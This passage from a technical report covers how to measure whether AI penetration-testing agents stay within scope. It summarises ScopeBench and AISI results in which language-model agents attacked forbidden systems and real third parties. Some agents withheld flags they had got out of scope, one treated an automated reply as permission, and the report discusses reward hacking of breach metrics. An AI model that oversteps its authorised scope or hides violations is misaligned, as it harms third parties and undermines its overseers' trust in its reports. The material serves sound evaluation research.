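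The objection is correct for tests of that kind, and the definitions can accommodate it. If the client wants every machine on a list tested, every machine on the list is a target. The minimal compromise set is then the whole list, provided that an attacker can reach all of it without going through other hosts, and only hosts off the list can count as excess. In such a test, the hosts needed for the goal are the same as the hosts the client allowed. In most other tests they differ, and an evaluator has to measure them separately.

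### Need and permission

NIST has the parties agree on the rules during the planning phase. Suppose that the rules for the ten-host network put the user machines, U1 to U5, off limits and allow everything else, and that the targets are still S1 and B1. A compromised host can then fall into any of four groups:

| | The rules allow it | The rules forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| **The goal requires it** | S1: ordinary work | A user machine, if the servers' link to the database is missing: the agent should stop and report that it can't reach the target |
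| **The goal doesn't require it** | S2: an excess host, but no breach | A user machine in the original network: an excess host and a breach |

Whether need or permission matters more depends on what the client asked for. If the client wants to know whether an intruder could reach the payroll database, both apply because the client has named a target. If the client wants a full list of weaknesses, only permission is useful for judging host compromises, though crashed services are still unwelcome. Permission also governs bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) points out that a real flaw is worth nothing to a bounty agent that went out of scope to find it, and that going out of scope may be a crime. A simulated training run has no client, so need is the only yardstick until the evaluator writes rules.

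The rules can also change what the goal requires. In the altered ten-host network, where D1 can reach only the user machines and the user machines can attack servers, the one minimal compromise set is {D2, S1, B1}. If the rules forbid D2, an obedient agent has to take the detour through D1 and U1. Against the unrestricted minimum it has two excess hosts, although it did exactly what it should have. The evaluator should therefore search only among the permitted hosts $S$:

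$$m_S = \min_{M \subseteq S} |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad T \subseteq R(M).$$

Here $m_S$ is 4, against 3 without the rules, so obeying them requires one extra machine. (This formula and the table are constructed from the earlier definitions.) If the search finds no set, an agent that obeys the rules cannot complete the task.

### ScopeBench: tasks that only a breach can complete

Caldwell and colleagues built ScopeBench, a benchmark of 30 tasks for language-model agents, each set in a small web application that runs in its own isolated environment. The agent has to find a flag, an unpredictable string that shows it reached the protected data, and write it to a file. The flag always lies behind a boundary that the scope statement tells the agent not to cross, so the agent cannot complete a task without going out of scope. All six researchers work for dreadnode, a security company, and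 one use they propose for the benchmark is to compare safety controls, including a check on proposed actions that they developed. They have released the tasks and every recorded run, so others can test their conclusions.

In one task, the agent gets an ordinary analyst's account on a helpdesk portal and has to find out whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The agent may request the ticket as the analyst, because the client asked for that test, but the portal denies the request. The agent can read the code only by changing the ticket's owner, which the scope prohibits. An agent that stops after the denial has gone as far as the scope allows.

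Eight models attempted each of 30 tasks under three sets of instructions. One set stated that no restrictions applied. The other two stated the same boundary, one in a casual message and the other in a formal brief that listed what was in scope, what was out of scope and the rules of engagement. Each model attempted each task three times under each set of instructions, for a total of $30 \times 3 \times 3 \times 8 = 2{,}160$ runs, 720 without a scope and 1,440 with one. Each run was limited to 100 tool calls and one hour.

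Caldwell and colleagues call the record of a run a trajectory, $\tau$. For each tool call $a_k$ in it, let $y$ be 1 if the call violates the scope $\sigma$ and 0 if not. The label for the whole run is

$$Y(\tau, \sigma) = \max_{1 \le k \le N} y(a_k, \tau, \sigma),$$

so a single forbidden call puts the run out of scope. Let $M(\tau)$ be 1 if the agent submitted the right flag. Capability, violation rate and adherence are then

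$$P_{\text{raw}} = \Pr[M = 1 \mid \text{no scope}], \qquad R_\sigma = \Pr[Y = 1 \mid \sigma], \qquad A_\sigma = 1 - R_\sigma.$$

In a scoped run, $M$ can never exceed $Y$. An agent that submits the flag must have obtained it through a forbidden action, so a pass proves a violation without anyone having to read the log. The share of scoped runs that pass, which the researchers call the mechanical violation rate, is therefore a lower bound on $R_\sigma$.

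A flag checker records every failure the same way, so a failure does not show that the agent stayed in scope. The agent may have declined to cross the boundary, but it may also have lacked the skill to cross it, misunderstood the extra instructions, or crossed it and found nothing. Some agents obtained the flag through a forbidden action, recognised that they had gone out of scope, and spent their remaining turns looking for a permitted route without submitting the flag.

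Caldwell and colleagues report the drop in the pass rate when a scope is added, which they call the hesitation delta, but for the same reason they don't rely on it. The delta can't be larger than the model's pass rate without a scope, so a weak model has a small delta however well it behaves. Trinity Large Thinking, for example, passed 12.2% of its unscoped runs and had a delta of only 7.8 points, but it had the highest adherence of the eight models.

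### How the judge fills the gap

The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to classify each failure, and gave it tools for searching the complete run. They also gave this judge the agent's instructions and a private rubric that listed the forbidden systems, identities and operations, but didn't tell it which model had produced the run. For each violation, the judge had to cite the offending call and the clause that the call broke. A forbidden call counted even if the target returned an error, but thinking about making one didn't.

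With $J$ for the judge's verdict, the combined label is

$$\widehat{Y} = M + (1 - M)\,J.$$

The judge can add violations but can't remove one that the flag has already proved.

Caldwell and colleagues checked the judge twice. They first compared it with five human annotators, who had marked individual calls in 100 runs, and used the majority view as the reference. The majority found a violation in 74 runs. The judge flagged all 74 and nine others, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of $17/26 = 65.4\%$. In eight of those nine, one or two annotators had also seen a violation, so the judge mostly erred where the humans disagreed. The researchers had the same 100 runs available while developing the judge, so this first check was not an independent test.

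For the second check, one expert labelled 100 failed runs from the main experiment without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged half of these runs and cleared the other half. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flagged runs and found no violation in the 50 cleared ones. Because the judge had cleared far more runs than it had flagged overall, the researchers reweighted the sample and got a specificity of 90.5%.

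Those rates allow a correction. If $m$ is the mechanical violation rate and $q$ is the share of failed runs that the judge flags, then the adjusted violation rate is

$$\widetilde{R} = m + (1-m)\,\frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1},$$

with $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity. For Claude Opus 4.8, $m$ is 0.094 and $q$ is 0.227. Without the correction its violation rate is $0.094 + 0.906 \times 0.227 = 0.30$. With it, the fraction becomes $0.132/0.905 \approx 0.146$ and the violation rate falls to about 0.23.

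The judge's measured sensitivity of 100% is uncertain. A check of 50 cleared runs found no violations, but at 95% confidence the judge could still have missed violations in up to 5.8% of such runs, since $1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$. It cleared 882 runs in all, so it could have missed up to about 50 violations.

### Capability and adherence in eight models

The table gives percentages. Each capability figure comes from 90 runs and each of the others from 180 runs with a scope.

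| Model | Capability | Mechanical violation rate | Adherence | Adjusted adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1 | 9.4 | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 67.8 | 23.3 | 42.8 | 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 18.9 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 65.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4 | 20.0 | 60.6 | 66.9 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2 | 4.4 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
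| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2 | 4.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 |

Capability ranges from 12.2% to 81.1% and adherence from 34.4% to 86.7%, with no simple relationship between them. Claude Opus 4.8 is 10 points more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35.6 points more adherent. The adherence difference is well outside the noise, since the 95% intervals are 57 to 82 for Opus and 22 to 48 for Sonnet. The ten-point gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.2 could be noise, because their intervals overlap heavily.

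The two weakest models have the highest adherence, and part of the reason must be that they seldom got near the boundary. Dividing the mechanical violation rate by capability roughly adjusts for this, by estimating how much of its ability a model still used after the scope had forbidden it. The ratio is 12% for Claude Opus 4.8, 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 36% for Trinity, the most adherent model in the table. Caldwell and colleagues don't report this ratio, and for Trinity it rests on only 11 passes without a scope and 8 with one. Still, it suggests that a weak agent's low violation rate may rise as its skills improve.

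Across the 1,440 scoped runs, the flags proved 227 violations and the judge found another 331. In 46 of those, the flag appeared in the agent's log but the agent never submitted it, so a simple text search would have caught them. In the other 285, the agent made a forbidden call but never saw the flag, so detecting the violation required reading the agent's actions in context. If the expert's rate of 36 in 50 holds for all 331, about 240 are real violations, and the overall violation rate is about 32% instead of 39%. At either rate, a benchmark that checked only flags would have missed at least half of the violations.

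The formality of the rules made no consistent difference to how often models violated them. The violation rate was 0.4 points lower with the casual message than with the formal brief, with an interval from 5.0 points lower to 4.2 points higher. Some models violated the rules more often with the casual message and others less often. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 11.1 points higher with the casual message.

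Caldwell and colleagues present their results as a pilot of the method, not a safety ranking. Every task forces the agent to choose between the goal and the rules, which they call maximal goal pressure, and they ask readers to treat the violation rates as upper bounds for work in which a permitted route also exists. The rates probably are upper bounds, but the study doesn't test this, and an agent could still prefer a forbidden shortcut to a longer permitted route. All 30 tasks involve web applications, not the multi-host networks that NASim and CybORG simulate. The format resembles a hacking competition, so a model may have inferred that it was being tested and become more or less careful. Because $Y$ is a yes-or-no label, one blocked request counts as much as fifty successful intrusions.

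### Counting runs and counting actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published two sets of results in 2026 that measure breaches in different units. The first came from a simulation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a test based on recent incidents in which models had attacked real software projects without permission. A supply-chain attack targets software to reach the people who use it. GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions at a higher rate than OpenAI's two earlier models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.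 It says the test's main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation.

These figures are the shares of runs with a completed attack. Runs in which the agent tried and failed don't count toward the 29.2%, so the share of runs with any forbidden action is probably higher. In ScopeBench's terms, the 29.2% figure is closer to the mechanical violation rate than to $R_\sigma$.

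The second set comes from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers 122 runs of a cyber evaluation that gave seven models open internet access, again without the filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The shares and averages below are calculated from these totals.

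| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 0.16 |

The 19 cases occurred in 8.2% of the 122 runs. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, which is nearly double the true share of runs. The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the behaviour. AISI explains that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Another analyst might have counted that activity as one action or fifty without changing the share of runs.

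The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left material in public that later agents found and used. A breach in one run may therefore have made a breach in the next more likely. To treat runs as separate samples, evaluators have to remove everything an agent leaves behind before the next run starts.

The share of runs with at least one scope breach rises with the length of the run, even if the agent behaves identically at every step. If an agent breaches scope with probability $p$ at each step, independently, the chance of at least one breach in $T$ steps is $1 - (1-p)^T$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 14% after 15 steps and 63% after 100. Evaluators should therefore report the share of runs with a breach, the number of breaching actions per run and the length of the runs.

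The simulated and live figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% and 2.9%, measure different things. The tasks differed, and one figure counts completed attacks while the other counts runs with any unsanctioned action. The live evaluation also had a fault that resembles ScopeBench's design. In some runs, AISI misconfigured the prompt, and the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because in some runs an agent acted the same way when it had everything it needed. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

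It is also unclear whether those 19 actions broke a stated rule. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. AISI intended the simulated network to be the boundary, and a list of permitted networks clearly doesn't license attacks on third parties. Still, an evaluator who counted only actions against systems named as out of scope might have counted none of the 19, so a scope should list what is permitted and forbid everything else.

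That rule alone may not settle every case. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an out-of-scope action and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. The log should therefore include every request for permission and the exact reply, and the rules should state in advance who can extend the scope.

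### Adding a scope list to NASim

Most of this is easier in NASim because every action has a type and a target address, so a program can check each action against a list that defines the scope, without a judge. This report proposes the procedure below, which is not built into NASim. The list should be in a separate file so that the evaluator can run one network under several sets of rules without changing the scenario.

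```
scope:                        # anything not listed is forbidden
    D1, D2:  scan, exploit
    S1, B1:  scan, exploit, escalate
    S2:      scan

after each step t:
    (kind, target) = type and address of the requested action
    b[t]     = 0 if kind is in scope[target], else 1
    error[t] = connection, permission, undefined or none
```

The scope doesn't list the user machines, so any action aimed at one is a breach. The agent may scan S2 but not attack it. On the DMZ servers it may break in but not escalate to root, so that form of excess privilege is also a breach. But some exploits give root immediately, and the program would classify them as ordinary exploits. If the client's rule limits the access itself, and not just the escalation step, the evaluator also has to compare each host's access level in the true state with that host's limit.

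For one episode, the log gives the number of breaching actions and whether there was a breach at all:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t, \qquad Y = \max_t b_t.$$

Averaging $Y$ over all evaluation episodes gives the violation rate, and one minus that rate is adherence, as in ScopeBench. Suppose one agent aims a single exploit at a user machine in each of 20 episodes out of 100, and another aims 30 in each of two episodes out of 100. The first has a violation rate of 20% and 0.2 breaching actions per episode. The second has a rate of 2% and 0.6 actions per episode, so the first is worse by violation rate and the second by actions per episode. Both measures include failed attempts, and the evaluator reports the type of error alongside them. The evaluator can also report the number of forbidden hosts that the agent actually compromised.

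Evaluators need to decide before the first run whether a subnet scan can breach the scope. A scan from D1 targets D1, so the program above permits it, but the scan also finds U1 to U5. Counting this as contact with five forbidden machines would make every successful attack a breach, because NASim's agents can attack only hosts they have discovered, and the scan from D1 covers the user machines and the servers together. A workable rule is to permit discovery, forbid any action aimed at a particular user machine, and state this in the published scope.

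The agent also has to be able to observe the scope, or the count won't measure whether it complies. A NASim agent doesn't read instructions, so if it trained without a scope, its breaches show only how it behaves without one. An agent that picks its targets at random aims at a user machine about half the time and will almost certainly breach the scope within ten steps ($1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$). To make the scope observable, the evaluator can add a few values to each host's observation that show which operations are permitted there, and train the agent with a penalty for ignoring them. The permitted hosts should vary between training episodes, so that the agent has to use those values instead of memorising which machines to avoid. Blocking forbidden actions in the environment is safer for the network, but it makes the violation rate zero by construction, so the evaluator can measure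 only how often the agent succeeds within the rules.

An evaluator with access to the true state can also improve on ScopeBench's dead ends. Caldwell and colleagues audit each task for unintended permitted routes, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove there are none. In NASim, the search for $m_S$ determines whether such a route exists. If no set of permitted hosts and access levels reaches the targets, every successful episode contains a breach. If the search finds such a set, the agent can succeed without a breach. Running the same agent on both kinds of network would show how much of its violation rate comes from the pressure of an impossible task, a comparison that ScopeBench's pilot leaves for future versions.

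## Comparing agents and reporting the results

Suppose two agents each attack the ten-host network 200 times. Agent P compromises all seven unneeded hosts in 20 episodes and none in the other 180. Agent Q compromises one unneeded host in 140 episodes and none in the other 60. Both agents average 0.7 excess hosts per episode, so a results table that gave only the mean would not show the difference between them.

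| Excess hosts over 200 episodes | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Interquartile mean | 0 | 0.9 |
| Share of episodes with any excess | 10% | 70% |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 7 | 1 |

Q probably makes the same mistake regularly, such as breaking into both DMZ servers, and its developers would notice it in almost any small sample of episodes. P compromises no unnecessary hosts in nine out of ten episodes but takes over the whole network in the other one. Most network owners would worry more about P, but P looks better on both the median and the interquartile mean.

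The interquartile mean is popular in reinforcement learning, but it is a poor measure of harm here. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes computing it by sorting the $n$ results, dropping the lowest and highest $\lfloor n/4 \rfloor$, and averaging the rest. With 200 episodes, that removes 50 from each end, including all 20 of P's bad episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the statistic makes comparisons less sensitive to outlying training runs. That is sensible when a lucky run could make an algorithm look good, but a measure of harm shouldn't discard the most harmful episodes.

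*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case and tail figures for safety-critical tasks, and defines the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a cost $L$ as

$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid L \ge q_\rho(L)\big],$$

where $q_\rho$ is the value that a share $\rho$ of the outcomes don't exceed. For P and Q at $\rho = 0.95$ this gives 7 and 1. Host counts contain many ties, though, and the formula includes every tied episode. An agent with seven excess hosts in 4 episodes, one in 30 and none in 166 has a $q_{0.95}$ of 1, so the formula averages 34 episodes and gives 1.7. Its ten worst episodes average 3.4. Evaluators should therefore sort the episodes and average the worst 5% directly.

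### Which figures to publish

For excess hosts, an evaluator should publish the mean, the share of episodes with any excess, the mean of the worst 5%, and the maximum. Publishing the number of episodes at each value of $E$ is even better, because readers can compute any other statistic from those counts. On the ten-host network there are only eight of them, for 0 to 7 excess hosts. On generated networks, the evaluator should group these results by the number of hosts the goal required, because an average over easy and hard networks depends on the proportion of each.

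The same figures suit excess privilege and breaches of scope, but not attributable disruption, because each episode's value is a difference between two noisy runs. The worst 5% of those differences would consist mostly of episodes in which noise made the attacked run look worse and the sleeping run look better. For disruption, the mean difference and its interval are safer.

### Agents that fail early look tidy

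An agent that gets stuck in the DMZ can't break into the rest of the network. Suppose a third agent, R, reaches the goal in 80 of 200 episodes, while P and Q each reach it in 190.

| Mean per episode | Agent Q | Agent R |
|---|---|---|
| Excess hosts, all episodes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Excess hosts, successful episodes | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Excess hosts, failed episodes | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Attempted excess, all episodes | 0.90 | 2.10 |

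Over all episodes, R appears to cause slightly less collateral compromise than Q, but mostly because its exploits fail. When it succeeds, R compromises twice as many unneeded hosts as Q. Counting failed attacks as well, it attacks more than twice as many.

Looking only at successes creates a different bias, because agents succeed on different networks. Suppose half the networks are easy and half are hard. One agent solves only the easy ones, with an average of 0.5 excess hosts. Another solves every network, averaging 0.4 excess hosts on the easy ones and 1.6 on the hard ones. The stronger agent's average over its successes is 1.0, twice the weaker agent's, even though it did better on the easy networks. An evaluator can also compare the agents on only the networks both solved, which gives 0.4 against 0.5 in this example.

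Failed runs also need their own row because agents can do harm in them. In ScopeBench, Trinity Large Thinking, one of the two least capable models, obtained and submitted the flag in only 8 of its 180 scoped runs. Caldwell and colleagues' judge found another 16 runs in which the model crossed the boundary without seeing the flag. Counting only its successful runs would have missed two thirds of the violations found.

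### Comparing agents at equal success

P and Q have the same success rate, so an evaluator can compare their excess directly. For agents with different success rates, it helps to plot excess against success rate, as Caldwell and colleagues plot capability against adherence. An agent that succeeds at least as often as another and has no more excess is at least as good overall. If one agent succeeds more often and the other has less excess, the plot shows the trade-off, and the network's owner has to choose between them.

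In NASim the evaluator can plot each agent's mean excess against its success rate without further runs. The log lists the hosts compromised after every step, so an evaluation with a limit of 500 steps also contains the results for limits of 50, 100 and 200, provided the agent can't see how many steps it has left. For each limit, the evaluator computes the success rate and the mean excess up to that step. Two agents with different final success rates may both pass through 80%, and the evaluator can compare their mean excess at that rate.

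Researchers who train robots to stay within safety limits have a related convention. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports reward and safety cost separately. A policy wins a task if it has the highest reward among the policies whose cost, averaged over evaluation episodes, stays under a fixed limit. An evaluator of attackers could similarly choose the agent with the highest success rate among those below a limit on excess. A limit on mean excess would not be enough on its own. P averages 0.7 excess hosts per episode, so it would pass a limit of one even though it takes over the entire network in a tenth of its attacks. A second limit, on the mean of the worst 5% of episodes, would exclude it.

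It is tempting to combine everything into one score, such as

$$\text{score} = \text{success rate} - \lambda \times \text{mean excess}.$$

Tomilin and colleagues include among their baselines a learning algorithm that subtracts cost, weighted by $\lambda$, from reward. Using this score to report results has three problems. It gives P and Q the same score whatever $\lambda$ is. The ranking of other agents depends on $\lambda$, which has no obviously correct value. And a large enough $\lambda$ makes doing nothing the best strategy. Q scores $0.95 - 0.70\lambda$ and an agent that never acts scores 0, so the idle agent scores higher than Q once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.36. For R, which scores $0.40 - 0.66\lambda$, the threshold is only about 0.61. Anyone who needs a single score for a leaderboard should also publish the separate reward and cost figures and show the ranking for several values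 of $\lambda$.

### Network seeds, policy seeds and training seeds

An agent's results depend on three random seeds. The network seed determines which network the agent faces and, in most simulators, whether its exploits work. The policy seed determines which actions the agent takes when its choices are partly random. The training seed determines which agent results from training.

In CAGE 4, policy seeds accounted for most of the variation in a defender's score. When Rice and colleagues ran the same defender several times on the same 100 networks, one run beat another in 66 episodes, a margin that would be significant under a standard test. Their baseline run for one defender also turned out to be the best of six, 40.3 points above the average, so a new agent compared with it would have looked worse than it was. They recommend running the same policy at least twice before interpreting any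 comparison, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

An agent's results also depend on whether it samples its actions from its learned probabilities or always takes the most probable one. The defender KEEP scored −187.32 when sampling and −552.22 when always taking the most probable action, on the same networks and with the same trained weights. An attacker's footprint could change as much, so the evaluator should choose one mode and report it.

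Differences between training runs can be larger still. Rice and colleagues continued training one KEEP checkpoint three times with different seeds, against a more aggressive attacker. Compared with the original checkpoint, the three versions scored 65.7 points lower, 92.9 higher and 119.3 lower. Someone who ran only the second would have concluded that more training helps.

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, six of them on penetration testing. Of the 66, 38 (57.6%) discussed neither multiple training runs nor variance, and only 22 analysed both. The reviewers recommend doing at least five training runs, with 20 or 50 for stronger claims, and reporting 95% confidence intervals, the interquartile range and risk-sensitive measures such as CVaR.

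Five runs may be too few. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), five are almost never enough for strong claims, and 30 can be too few when the results are heavily skewed. Counts of excess hosts are often skewed, as with P. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, puts the minimum for trustworthy bootstrap intervals at about 100 seeds for each pairing of algorithm and environment. Tomilin and colleagues used ten because their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. Their finding shows when adding seeds no longer narrows an interval much, but not whether the interval contains the true value as often as it should, which is what *Position* tested.

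Even 20 runs can leave a sizeable difference unresolved. In an experiment by McFadden and colleagues, an agent that looks for flaws in websites found 75.2% of them with its original design (95% interval 59.4 to 90.9) and 85.3% with a corrected one (76.7 to 94.0), over 20 runs. They call the improvements significant. If the two sets of runs were independent, however, the difference of 10.1 points has an interval of roughly

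$$10.1 \pm \sqrt{15.8^2 + 8.7^2} \approx 10.1 \pm 18,$$

which includes zero.

An evaluator who can do only five or ten training runs should still do them and report every run's result, so that readers can see the spread. Faster simulators make more runs practical. NASimJax runs up to 80 times as fast as NASim, according to Simon and colleagues, so 20 training runs in NASimJax may take less time than one in NASim.

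A confidence interval also describes the average of the agents that a training method produces, but a company usually deploys only one of them. If nine trained agents have no excess and the tenth behaves like P, the method's average is 0.07 excess hosts, but a company that deploys one of the ten at random has a one-in-ten chance of getting the tenth. When the range across individual agents matters, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests tolerance intervals, which describe that range.

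### Intervals for differences and for zeros

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the results already in hand. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes it for two algorithms: resample each algorithm's results, take the difference between the means, repeat many times, and read the interval from the spread of the differences. Here is a version for attack agents, constructed to keep both the training runs and the shared networks in the calculation:

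```
for b in 1 ... 10000:
    nets    = resample(networks)             # same list for both methods
    runs_A  = resample(training runs of A)
    runs_B  = resample(training runs of B)
    diff[b] = mean_excess(runs_A, nets) - mean_excess(runs_B, nets)
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of diff
```

The function `mean_excess` averages over the policy seeds for each run and network. Five training runs give only 126 different resamples of each method's runs, so the interval is probably too narrow.

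Researchers can pair training runs as well as networks. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 training seeds, starts run $i$ of every variant from the same random state, and averages the 50 differences. But pairing runs may remove little noise, because two methods that learn differently soon use their random numbers for different purposes.

Evaluators have to resample whole networks, because episodes on the same network tend to resemble one another. Caldwell and colleagues resampled their 30 tasks this way and report an interval of 57.2% to 81.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, whose adherence was 70%. Treating its 180 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 63% to 77%, little more than half as wide. An evaluator who runs 20 policy seeds on each of 10 networks has 200 episodes, but a sample of only 10 networks for drawing conclusions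 about other networks.

A count of wins shows how often one agent does better than the other, which the interval leaves out. Suppose P's bad episodes are spread evenly over Q's good and bad ones. Then P has less excess than Q in 126 episodes and more in 20, and they tie in 54. A sign test, which uses only which agent did better in each episode, would strongly favour P, although the means are identical. Rice and colleagues found a milder disagreement between the mean and the sign test. One of their supervised defenders beat its control by 12.5 points on average, with an interval of 0.1 to 25.7, but it won only 57 of 100 episodes, and the sign test gave $p = 0.129$. A few large wins can largely determine the mean score, as a few disastrous episodes can the mean excess.

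The bootstrap fails when every result is zero, because resampling a hundred zeros always gives zero. If an agent with a true breach rate $p$ runs 100 independent episodes, the chance of seeing no breach is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3.0\%.$$

If an agent causes no breaches in 100 episodes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its breach rate is about 3%. The two-sided Wilson interval, which *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses for zero counts, reaches 3.7% for 100 episodes and 7.1% for 50. Ruling out a breach rate of 1% with the one-sided bound takes 299 episodes without a breach.

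A small evaluation can miss the bad episodes of an agent like P. One in ten of P's episodes is bad, so the chance that 30 episodes, the number Schwartz ran for each agent, include no bad ones is $0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$. For ten episodes, it is 35%.

### Checking the metric on attackers with known habits

Before using any of this to compare learned agents, an evaluator should check the metric on attackers whose behaviour is known in advance. On the ten-host network the expected number of excess hosts can be worked out by hand:

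| Scripted attacker | What it does | Expected excess hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Takes a minimal compromise set and stops | 0 |
| Sweeper | Takes every host in a subnet before moving on | 2 to 7, depending on the order of subnets |
| Random | Takes a random reachable host each time | about 4.8 |
| Idle | Does nothing | 0, with no successes |

The sweeper has an excess of 2 if it goes from the DMZ to the servers and then to the database, and 7 if it also takes the user machines before it finishes. The random attacker's 4.8 assumes that every host it can reach is equally likely to be compromised next, and that the step limit is long enough for it to reach the goal. With a short limit, it could fail early and have a lower excess than the sweeper without being more careful.

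The numbers help find mistakes as well as confirm the order of the agents. If the planner scores 7, the logger is probably counting scanned hosts as compromised. If the idle attacker scores above zero, the count may include the starting foothold.

CAGE 2 includes two suitable attackers, B-line and Meander. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, explain that B-line reads its shortest route from a predefined list of hosts, so it should have no excess hosts, or almost none. Meander works through whole subnets and should have many. If B-line has several, either its list isn't the shortest path or the evaluator's reachability graph is wrong.

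The defender's score would give the opposite ranking. Wolk and colleagues reprint the organisers' results for a defender that does nothing, where a larger loss means a more damaging attacker:

| Episode length | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | −218.65 | −39.31 |
| 50 steps | −480.17 | −267.60 |
| 100 steps | −1134.03 | −972.43 |

The defender loses more points to B-line than to Meander at every episode length because B-line reaches the operational server sooner and then disrupts it at every step. Subtracting one row from the next shows the effect of Meander's larger footprint. Between steps 50 and 100, the defender loses 13.1 points per step to B-line and 14.1 to Meander. Under Kiely and colleagues' reward formula, the additional point could come from one more server under root control or ten more ordinary hosts. If an evaluator's host count ranks B-line above Meander, it probably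 measures speed instead of footprint.

For this check, the defender should do nothing, so that evictions don't distort the count. Episodes should last at least 50 steps, which Nyberg and Johnson say is enough for an unopposed Meander to reach the server. The count should stop when the attacker first disrupts the server, because CAGE 2 episodes continue after that.

Nyberg and Johnson also made six smaller versions of the CAGE 2 network, each with one more host removed than the last, and kept only removals that left both attackers able to reach the server. They used these versions to test whether defenders generalise, but they would also provide a second check, because removing hosts that aren't on B-line's list should leave B-line's footprint unchanged and shrink Meander's.

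### When the metric becomes a reward

Once a developer has a count of excess hosts, an obvious next step is to subtract it from the agent's reward. Training then rewards the agent for lowering the count by any means available, including ones the developer didn't intend. McFadden and colleagues warn that misaligned rewards can teach security agents to earn high returns through behaviour that undermines security, a problem known as reward hacking. Their example is a defender that learns to lock every account, which earns a good score but leaves nobody able to use the network. None of the NASim works examined earlier trained an attacker on a count of excess hosts, so the cases below are predictions.

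An agent that never attacks has no excess, so too large a penalty on excess can train an agent to do nothing. Suppose that five user machines look identical, one of them is the target, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and loses $\lambda$ for each unneeded machine it breaks into. An agent that attacks until it finds the target breaks into two unneeded machines on average, so its expected reward is $1 - 2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is more than 0.5, the best policy is never to attack. A developer could avoid this by training for the least excess among policies that reach the goal at least, say, 95% of the time.

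An agent can also keep its count low by doing harm that the count leaves out. If the count includes only hosts held at the end of the episode, a CAGE 4 attacker can use its Withdraw action to leave machines just before the end. If it includes only hosts with root access, an agent can settle for user access on every machine it doesn't need. If it includes every compromised host but no service failures, an agent can repeat a risky exploit on a needed server many times instead of taking a gentler route that compromises one excess host. If it includes only hosts the agent has taken over, an agent in CyberBattleSim could collect working passwords for other machines and never log in.

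In ScopeBench, some agents broke the rules to get the flag and then didn't submit it. If a developer trained agents with a penalty for submitted flags only, an agent that broke in and withheld the flag would avoid the penalty, just like one that never broke in. Training on this outcome check could easily teach agents to withhold flags instead of following the rules.

The best protection is to keep some measures out of training. A developer who penalises excess hosts during training can also measure attempted excess, excess privilege, breaches and service failures on networks the agent hasn't seen. If the number of excess hosts falls and the other measures stay the same or improve, the agent has probably become more careful, but if failed attacks on unneeded machines rise, it has probably just become less successful at breaking in.

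### A sample results table

Every number in the table below is invented for illustration. The table covers agents P, Q and R, each run for 200 episodes on the ten-host network in NASim with the user machines off limits. The goal required compromising 3 of the 10 hosts. The intervals treat episodes as independent, which is reasonable because there is only one network.

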